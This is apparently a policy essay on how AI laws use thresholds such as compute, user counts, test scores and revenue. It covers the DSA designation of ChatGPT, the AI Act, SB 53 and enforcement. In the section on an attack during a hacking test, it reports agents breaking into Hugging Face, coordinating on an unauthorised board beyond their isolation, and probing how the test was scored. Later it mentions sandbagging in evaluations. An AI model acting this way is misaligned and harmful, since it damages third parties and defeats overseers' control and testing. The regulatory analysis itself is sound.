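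These models have many users. ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that the share of Chinese open models rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% within a few months of 2025. The headline's "global usage" is about 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models. That leaves out nearly everyone who uses ChatGPT, so the true share is probably much lower.

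Denain and Wu (2026) explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* why a follower can get by with less compute. They estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. Over roughly comparable periods, the shares at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. Most of the rest went on experiments and on models that the companies never released. A rival that can see which ideas worked can skip many of those experiments, or train on the leader's answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Denain and Wu don't consider the evidence conclusive, because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error.

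A company trigger based on spending would also have missed the two followers. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai $216 million, far below the $1 billion threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as both companies together.

Epoch AI finds that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average and never by less than four. A threshold that covers the leading American models would therefore usually give warning of a new danger months before a cheaper model catches up. But it would not impose the same duties on cheaper models with the same ability, such as R1.

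### A dangerous model with few customers

The triggers fail the other way round with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic described Mythos as its most capable system for coding and autonomous tasks. In April 2026 it limited access to vetted partners through Project Glasswing. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, Anthropic said it did this to reduce misuse, especially for cybercrime, and to give defenders time to prepare. The commentary repeats a claim that people without security training had used the model to find software flaws and write working attacks.

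Mythos probably took well over 10^25 FLOP to train, since Epoch's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, released a year earlier, is 1.5 × 10^26. A hacking test would also have caught it, since Mythos completed nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's tests on a small budget.

A user count would have missed Mythos while only a few partner companies had access. That is reasonable if the worry is bias, because so few companies cannot spread it through society. But the main dangers of a model like Mythos are theft of its parameters and misuse by a partner, and both exist as soon as the model does. A law that relied on user counts would have imposed no duties on Anthropic until it opened the model to the public, after the months when attackers stood to gain most from a copy.

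Under the AI Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the Union in the course of commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A single European partner should therefore be enough to meet this definition, regardless of the total number of customers. The Mondaq commentary describes Anthropic's staged release as the kind of precaution that the Act's Code of Practice recommends, and predicts that other developers will follow.

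### An attack from inside a test

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), written soon afterwards, describes a single agent running on two OpenAI models, but METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found about 1,200 agents. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

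No customer had asked for any of this, so a trigger tied to users or release could have applied only if OpenAI already sold the two models to the public. Even then, it would have covered them because of their popularity, not the test.

Inference volume would have been no better. If each agent had used 50 million tokens, the budget in AISI's hacking tests, all 1,200 would have used 60 billion tokens, less than 1% of what OpenAI's API processed in a day in October 2025. A limit on compute per task could at least have applied to the test, but people who test for dangerous skills need large budgets.

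In this case, the harm came from the capability test itself. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and the company did not say that any model might have reached that level until more than three weeks after the attack. A trigger that depends on test results therefore also needs a rule about how to run the tests, and that rule must apply before the results come in.

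OpenAI would have met the remaining two conditions, compute and revenue, long before July, since its recent models were almost certainly trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and its revenue is far above $500 million. These two conditions are also the only ones in the table that a company can meet without a release or a test.

### What the laws say about internal use

California's SB 53 applies from the start of training, whether or not the developer plans a release. A large frontier developer must explain in its published framework how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of those assessments, every three months by default. OpenAI had these duties when the attack happened. They might have made it think harder about isolating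 its agents, but they don't give the state power to stop a test.

SB 53's duty to report incidents might not have applied. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It can also count as one if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. It is debatable whether an unauthorised message board meets that description.

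The AI Act's duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97 adds that the model duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If the two models were unreleased, OpenAI's test was probably outside the Act when it began. It is much less clear whether the test stayed outside after the agents broke into another company's systems. If OpenAI already sold the models in Europe, the duties to reduce systemic risk and report serious incidents applied.

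The Code of Practice goes further than the Act's text by asking signatories to manage systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI has signed it, but signing is voluntary. The Commission also could not investigate or fine providers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack.

Any duty to report also depends on the company knowing what its models have done. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

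## User-count triggers in force: ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and other laws

The AI Act treats user numbers only as criteria for the European Commission to weigh. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, has a user threshold that brings duties directly. It places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", making it the first AI chatbot in that tier.

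The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced that Reddit, a discussion site, and Roblox, a platform for user-made games, became "very large online platforms" on the day ChatGPT was designated. All three services had reported their own user numbers. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported about 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT search over the six months to 31 March 2026, more than three times the threshold.

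### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI has until January 2027, four months after the notification, to comply. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, including illegal content and harm to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must repeat the assessment every year and, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, before it releases any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

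An outside auditor will check OpenAI's compliance every year. The company must also give vetted researchers access to data, run a compliance team that is independent of the rest of the business, and keep a public archive of advertisements, which it had recently begun to show in ChatGPT in 31 European countries. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its global annual turnover for breaking the rules. It can also remove a designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a year.

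These duties suit the harms of wide use better than the AI Act's Code of Practice does, because they explicitly cover mental well-being and elections. The requirement to assess risks before releasing a critical function might cover an update like the flattering version of GPT-4o, if the Commission treats a change in a model's behaviour as a new function. Slaughter and May notes that companies have little guidance when their product changes as often as a chatbot does.

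The duties are mostly procedural, however. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, note that companies' reports do not address whether they are keeping users safe. Pornhub again declined to introduce site-wide age checks in its latest assessment, and its auditor rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Someone still has to make a company change after an audit finds that its service falls short.

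### Fourteen months from the published number to the duties

Providers of online search engines must publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI's successive figures make it possible to date each step.

| Date | What happened | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | End of an early reporting period | 11.2 million |
| 31 March 2025 | End of the next six-month period | 41.3 million |
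| 22 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its average for the six months to 30 September | 120.4 million |
| 10 April 2026 | The Commission says it is still assessing the figures | |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its average for the six months to 31 March | 159.1 million |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT | |
| 30 September 2026 | End of the latest six-month period | 185.6 million |
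| January 2027 | The extra duties begin | |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest is from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* reported the first published figure above the threshold.

The Commission designated ChatGPT 313 days after that publication, and the duties begin about fourteen months after the publication. But the average had probably crossed the threshold well before October. If it rose steadily from 41.3 million at the end of March 2025 to 120.4 million at the end of September, it passed 45 million around 9 April. On that estimate, the duties will start almost 21 months after ChatGPT search qualified for them. About six of those months passed before OpenAI published a qualifying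 figure, ten while the Commission decided, and four are the compliance period.

ChatGPT probably crossed the DSA's user threshold within weeks of the GPT-4o update that made it flatter users. OpenAI will not have to assess risks to mental well-being under the DSA until about 20 months after that update.

Nobody disputed the user count during the Commission's ten months of deliberation. In Reuters' *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (2026), a Commission spokesman acknowledged in April that OpenAI had reported more than 45 million users and said officials were assessing the information. Later that month, *European Commission Moving to Classify ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine'* (Chandler, 2026) relayed a report in the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that the decision would come within days, but it took another four months. The delay came largely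 from the question of what kind of service ChatGPT is, which a user threshold written for AI assistants would have avoided.

### Why the Commission called a chatbot a search engine

The DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and "returns results in any format". *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT meets this definition as a "hybrid service" because it responds to users' prompts and questions, "including by searching the web".

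The main objection to classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is that it does not work like Google. Mondaq's *EU Commission Classifies ChatGPT As A Search Engine* explains that ChatGPT has no web index of its own, mostly writes answers from patterns it learned in training, and looks things up online only when the search function is on. *Searching for Answers*, a February 2026 essay on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, argues that the law requires a functional reading, under which a service that writes a summary can be a search engine just as one that lists links can. The law's words "in any format" support this reading. OpenAI's conduct does too. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), the company's transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024.

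The Commission could have called ChatGPT an online platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this label might have helped OpenAI. Platform law generally protects a company from liability for what its users upload, so classifying a chatbot as a platform would suggest that the model's answers are somebody else's content. That is a good reason to avoid the label, but the law also defines a search engine as "an intermediary service", so the designation leaves open how far OpenAI is a mere intermediary for text its own model writes.

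News and legal commentary up to early December 2026 mention no court challenge by OpenAI and no other chatbot that has been designated separately. A company has two months and ten days to challenge an EU decision addressed to it, so OpenAI's deadline passed around 10 November. The EU courts publish new cases with some delay, so a challenge filed near the deadline could still come to light.

### What OpenAI counted and what the duties cover

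OpenAI counted only people who used ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine call them "only a slice" of its EU users, because most people use ChatGPT as a chat window that may not search the web. Counting only search users affected when ChatGPT crossed the DSA's user threshold. If a tenth of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 were in the EU, the whole service already had 50 million users there, while the published average for search was still 41.3 million.

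It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In an example Stan repeats from Politico, asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. On that reading, the designation would miss much of what worries people about chatbots, since someone confiding in one is probably not searching the web.

The designation can also be read more broadly, as covering ChatGPT's chat function. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, observes that the Commission named ChatGPT itself, although the user numbers came from search. The detailed decision was still unpublished the day after the announcement. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" whose risks the DSA requires a company to assess along with those of its service. They also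 mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, which is a precedent for a narrower reading. The broader reading seems to me the better one for ChatGPT, because the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first, but the courts may have to decide.

A DSA designation applies to a service, whereas the AI Act's systemic-risk duties apply to a model. If OpenAI replaced every model behind ChatGPT, the DSA duties would continue. Counting users per service also avoids a problem with counting them per model, which is that a company could stay under a threshold by spreading its users over several versions. A company can have DSA duties without having trained a model. If a start-up bought access to another developer's model and built a search assistant with 50 million EU users, the European Commission would designate the start-up rather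 than the developer.

The corresponding weakness is that the designation does not cover other companies' products that use the model. Hoeijmakers notes that it doesn't automatically extend to OpenAI's API. Many small apps could together reach a huge audience unnoticed, which is also a problem with counting users per model.

### A chatbot inside a designated platform

The Commission does not need to decide whether Grok is a search engine, because Grok is part of X, which is already designated as a very large online platform. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*). A chatbot inside a designated platform can therefore fall under the heaviest duties from launch, before its own users are counted.

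That did not prevent the sexualised images of January 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports that X has produced three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok as a risk. She distinguishes three variants of Grok and concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it in the reports. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The Commission is investigating, and its decision could also help settle what "related systems" means for ChatGPT.

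A user threshold determines which companies must write a risk assessment. X was over the threshold, but it left the feature that caused the harm out of its assessment.

### Close to the line

Counting methods hardly affect whether ChatGPT reaches the 45 million threshold, but they could easily decide it for Roblox, which estimated its EU average at 46.6 million. The table shows how much of each service's reported count would have to be removed, for example as duplicates or accidental visits, to bring it down to 45 million.

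| Service | Reported EU users | Distance above 45 million | Share of the count that would have to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox | 46.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.4% |
| Reddit | 57.2 million | 12.2 million | 21.3% |
| ChatGPT search | 159.1 million | 114.1 million | 71.7% |

A person who plays on a phone under one account and on a computer under another may be counted twice. In the earlier example of three hosts offering one model, overlaps of this kind made the total about 12% too high. An error of that size would mean Roblox had fewer than 42 million real users. An ordinary counting error is therefore larger than Roblox's margin over the threshold, though this doesn't show that Roblox overcounted.

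The EU has no binding method for counting users. The DSA allows the Commission to set one, but so far it has issued only guidance, in 2023. Most of the law on counting users therefore comes from court cases brought by companies.

### Zalando and Amazon

Zalando, a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, challenged its designation at the General Court, the EU court that hears such cases first. It argued that the DSA covers only its role as an intermediary, so the count should exclude customers who dealt with Zalando as a retailer. It also argued that the concept of an "active" user was too vague and that a user count was the wrong way to identify risky platforms.

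The court rejected Zalando's challenge on 3 September 2025. Zalando could not separate the visitors who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had not, so all of them counted. Garot explains in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* that a user is active if the service has exposed them to the information it hosts, even if they don't click, comment or buy anything.

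Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act* lists people a provider must count if it knows they saw the content: visitors who have not registered, who refused cookies, who used the app instead of the website, or who live in a country where the shop does not deliver. A provider may try to remove duplicates and accidental visits from the count. Companies commonly exclude anyone who leaves within a minimum time, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds. Zalando used 10 seconds.

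A provider must count duplicates and automated visitors if it cannot identify them without processing more personal data. The court accepted that some companies will overestimate their numbers as a result. It thought this did little harm because designation depends only on whether a count passes the threshold, whereas an underestimate would defeat the law's purpose. That reasoning works for a service with 150 million users, but for one with 44 million, a 3% overestimate is enough to trigger an annual audit and all the other duties.

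Amazon also challenged its designation, but the court upheld it in November 2025. Garot treats Zalando's as the more important case on how to count users. Zalando has appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

### A count can change after the decision

The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, in December 2023 and ended the designation in May 2025. The operator still wanted the court to annul the original decision, arguing that new data showed the site had never qualified (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The court rejected this argument in October 2026. It held that the Commission was entitled to rely on the information it had at the time, even though revised figures later fell below the threshold (PYMNTS, *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*).

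For companies near the user threshold, the ruling makes the first published figure very important. It also spares the regulator from defending every old decision against new user figures. In a related case about how to calculate user numbers, Google went to court over the Commission's refusal to recategorise its Shopping service, according to MLex's *Google says Shopping unit shouldn't be labelled very large online platform* (2026).

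### Meta, TikTok and the supervisory fee

Designated companies pay the Commission an annual fee that covers the cost of supervising them and rises with their number of users. Each company therefore has a reason to want a low count for itself and high counts for the others.

The Commission based the 2023 fee on estimates from two data firms, SensorTower and Similarweb, rather than the companies' own user counts. The companies had used different methods, some of them confidential, and there wasn't time to compare them fairly. The Commission applied one method to every company and attached it to each fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued over their fees.

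In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted most of this. The Commission may use a common method and rely on outside estimates. But it wrongly put the method in an annex to individual decisions, when the DSA requires a delegated act, to which the European Parliament and the Council can object. The court annulled the decisions on 10 September 2025 but kept them in effect until the Commission replaces them.

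The judgment matters beyond fees because the court held that the user count must mean the same thing throughout the DSA. Garot quotes the legal scholar Martin Husovec on the irony that the court has in effect restored the Commission's obligation to set a counting method, which the Commission had originally proposed but the final law made optional.

Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in February, in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers*, that the Commission had given lower priority to setting a method for counting users. The court allowed it at most twelve months, but that period starts only when the judgment becomes final, and the Commission has appealed. Until there is a method, each provider, including OpenAI, chooses its own.

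Mason Hayes & Curran points out another gap. Many providers publish no user count and say only that they have fewer than 45 million users, a practice the court noted without criticism. A chatbot with 4 million EU users can therefore publish the same statement as one with 44 million, so the public gets no warning that a service is about to cross the threshold.

### Lower thresholds in China, California and South Korea

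China, California and South Korea also have user thresholds, written for AI and all far lower than the DSA's. China's rules cover AI services that imitate human personality and companionship. The Chinese figures below are from the draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025, and may differ from those in the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026. California's figures are from its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) and the 2025 amendment, AB 853, that delayed the law's start from January to August 2026. South Korea's are from the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026.

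| Law | Number | Unit | Duty above the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Digital Services Act | 45 million | Average monthly users in the EU over six months | Risk assessment, audit, data access and more |
| China, human-like AI services (draft) | 1 million, or 100,000 | Registered users, or monthly active users | Carry out a security assessment and report it to the provincial authority |
| California, SB 942 | More than 1 million | Monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system | Offer a free tool that detects its output; mark images, video and audio as AI-made |
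| California, AB 853 | More than 2 million | Unique monthly users of a large online platform | From 2027, show users the origin data attached to content |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 1 million | Average daily users in Korea over three months | For a foreign company with no Korean office, appoint a local representative |

Three of these laws use a figure of one million, but each counts something different. Korea counts daily users, and a million of them is about 2% of the population; the monthly number would be higher. China's draft counts registered users, who may include many people who tried an app once and never returned, which is presumably why it has a separate, lower figure for active users. California counts "visitors or users" without specifying a method. It also doesn't clearly limit the count to Californians, since the law requires only that the system be publicly accessible in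 the state.

The Chinese threshold is the only one of these aimed at emotional dependence. The companion app in the earlier example, with its million users, would have ten times the draft's figure for active users but only about 2% of the DSA's threshold. The user count matters less in China than it seems to, though, because the draft also required an assessment when a provider first launched a human-like service, so reaching the number mainly makes a growing company reassess its service.

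California's duty is narrow. A hidden mark in a fake nude photograph helps prove that it is fake but doesn't stop anyone from making it. Korea's duty is narrower still. The user count only determines whether a foreign company must give the government a contact in the country, and the company's revenue can also trigger that requirement. The Korean decree uses training compute to trigger safety duties for the most powerful models, with the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the American state laws.

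## How AI laws check and enforce their triggers

Under the Digital Services Act, a company publishes its user count and the European Commission decides whether to designate the service. The AI Act also relies on the company's own figure, but a provider reports its training compute to the Commission and doesn't have to publish it. If a provider doesn't report it, the Commission has to learn about the model some other way.

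### From notification to reassessment

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, after learning that a training run will cross 10^25 FLOP. If a company books chips on 1 March for a run that it expects to take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, it must therefore notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training has not started. The notification must include the information that shows the model meets the condition.

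The company can argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is hard to do well before the model is finished and can be tested, because the company can cite only its plans and results from smaller models. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk class. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

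If the company doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may designate the model once it learns of it. The Commission can also designate a model under Annex XIII, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel that advises it. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under Article 90, the panel can send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. An alert must give reasons, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

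The provider of a designated model can ask for reassessment after six months if it has objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months to ask again. The paragraph on reassessment mentions only models designated under Annex XIII, not those classified because of their compute.

| Step | Who acts | Article | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
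| Notify the Commission | Provider | 52(1) | Two weeks |
| Argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Provider | 52(2) | With the notification |
| Accept or reject the arguments | Commission | 52(3) | None |
| Designate under Annex XIII | Commission | 52(4) | None |
| Ask for reassessment | Provider | 52(5) | Not before six months after the decision |
| Answer a request for information | Provider | 91 | Set in the request |
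| Give access for an evaluation | Provider | 92 | Set in the decision |
| Reply to preliminary findings before a fine | Provider | 101(2) | At least 21 days |

### No known designation under Annex XIII

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model under Annex XIII by early December 2026. Its guidance for providers, its enforcement announcements and the legal commentary on them mention no such decision. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have published one yet.

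So far, compute is the only trigger that has put models in the class. The seven criteria therefore remain untested, and nobody outside the Commission knows how it would weigh a large user count against a mediocre test score.

This could change if the European Commission raises the compute threshold of 10^25, which a Commission page for providers describes as "currently under review". If the Commission adopted the 10^26 that Erben and colleagues recommend, models between the two figures, such as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate), would lose the presumption. The Commission would then probably have to designate such a model to keep it in the class because of its users or abilities.

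### The first requests for information

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about break-ins by their models before the public knew (Reuters, in The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

Sources disagree about when the first formal requests went out. A law-firm commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and he may well have seen a request, since his firm represents providers. The earlier date also fits better with Euractiv's 26 August interview, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the requests had been sent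 that week.

The Commission sent two sets of requests. In one, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model's use after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright, because they had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia. She quotes a spokesman who used the figure of 30 for safety and copyright together, so it is unclear how many companies received the safety questions.

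Many of these companies may have had their first formal contact with the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules, over copyright duties, which apply regardless of the 10^25 threshold. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties.

In October Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the Commission's requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions about the incidents, asking how many there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

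In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission was questioning the companies again. They had reported incidents, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A reporting duty can't give regulators information that a company lacks, whichever trigger the law uses.

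Some news reports call this an investigation, but Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first step and said the Commission could still open a formal investigation. The Commission does not appear to have imposed a fine under the AI Act, or opened proceedings that could lead to one, by early December.

### Whether the Act applies to a model still in testing

The November questions concern incidents that began during tests, but the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a leading architect of the Act, want to close this gap, according to *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, an AFP article on Boursorama. They argue that the exclusion leaves people and businesses in Europe exposed to dangerous experiments.

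The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that the Act can apply during testing if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official similarly said that the Commission will not apply the rules to testing itself, but that they become applicable once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack.

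The Act's text gives that reading limited support. Article 2 withholds the exclusion from "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The model duties also fall on companies that place a model on the market, and an escape does not obviously count as doing so. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the question as the Act's first enforcement test, and a court may have to answer it.

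### What the Commission can inspect

If a provider's answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its own testing and safeguards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

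Under these rules, the Commission can request far more access than a customer gets, including the model's parameters, source code and hosting infrastructure. It may inspect and change the system's state while using the model, and it can demand every level of access that the provider's employees have. The provider must remove technical limits that materially impede the evaluation, so the Commission should be able to test a model without its usual safeguards. The Commission can also make the provider turn off logging of the Commission's work, which would keep the provider from learning the test questions.

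This access matters because outside testers usually have much less. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for strict AI rules, points out that they typically reach a model only through an API and can't examine its parameters or internal activity. It cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3, which warned that METR's set-up was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance by the model). Fuller access gives testers more ways to look for underperformance, though OpenAI's results with Astra suggest that they could still miss it.

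Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model either to check whether its provider is complying with its duties or to investigate the systemic risks of a model already in the systemic-risk class. If the Commission suspected that a small, unclassified model had a dangerous ability, it would have to justify the test as a check on the provider's existing duties, though the result might then support designating the model as a systemic risk.

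The EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation before it could test Claude Mythos Preview, which the US government had allowed only a few organisations abroad to use. An anonymous European official told AFP that this could happen again. The agency was not using the AI Office's new powers, so the case doesn't show that those powers fail, but a foreign government may restrict a model even if its developer is willing to provide access.

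The AI Office also has few people for this work. Soares reports that in July it had 145 staff, including 34 on its regulation and compliance team and 38 on its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that there will be 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. If that happens, the two teams at their July size would have more than two such models per person, on top of their other duties.

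### Fines in Brussels

The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit therefore applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million. A laboratory with a turnover of €6 billion could be fined up to €180 million, and a newcomer with €40 million up to €15 million, more than a third of its turnover, although the Commission must keep the fine proportionate.

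Providers risk these fines for breaking their duties under the Act, and also for ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers or refusing access for an evaluation. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models*, stresses that refusing a request is enough by itself to risk a fine. In practice, the Commission may give a company a second chance. The first requests were titled "Simple request for information", and Euractiv explains that if one goes unanswered, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine.

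Before imposing a fine for any of this, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court.

A fine may come too late to prevent harm, so the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. It can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

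### Enforcement in the American states

California has no equivalent of the European notification. Developers decide for themselves whether SB 53 covers them, the kind of self-assessment that Bommasani and colleagues warned about, and then publish the documents the law requires. The law gives no state body the power to test a model.

Only California's Attorney General can sue for the law's civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers and go up to $1 million per violation. A laboratory with $6 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about an hour and a half. The Attorney General can seek a penalty if a company fails to report an incident or publish a required document, makes a false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own safety framework.

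In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its duty under SB 53 to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to launch with a High rating for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI, which wrote the framework and can rewrite it, replied that the safeguards were required only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied.

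As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have announced a lawsuit or penalty under SB 53. Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating the recent incidents, but she named no state or law in the remark ECO reported.

New York's RAISE Act has not yet been enforced because it takes effect in January 2027. The state's Attorney General can then seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's disclosure statements will give New York, unlike California, a list of the companies that consider themselves covered.

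California's SB 53 requires a yearly review that could improve its triggers. From the start of 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law covers it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. At least the first two considerations favour compute and revenue over user counts and test scores.

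### Checking a company's figures

The triggers differ in who holds the evidence and whether anyone else can check it.

| Trigger | Who holds the data | Who else could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developer | A cloud company, if the developer rented its chips | Nobody can cheaply repeat the training run |
| Fine-tuning compute | The company that modifies the model | Its cloud company | The original model's total may be secret |
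| Capability tests | Developer and its evaluators | Anyone with enough access to the model | The model may underperform |
| Number of users | Each company that hosts the model | An auditor with access to the host's records | Privacy, and people who use several services |
| Inference volume | Developer or cloud company | Either one, if the other runs the service | Models running on private hardware |
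| Revenue | Company | Auditors and tax authorities | Which affiliates to include |

A regulator can check a compute claim by comparing figures that should agree. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute total and the training time, and a European Commission guide for providers confirms that the AI Office can ask for it. The Office can also ask how many chips the provider used.

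Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, from 10,000 chips that ran for 60 days. If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, the most they could have done is

10,000 × 10^15 × (60 × 86,400) ≈ 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP

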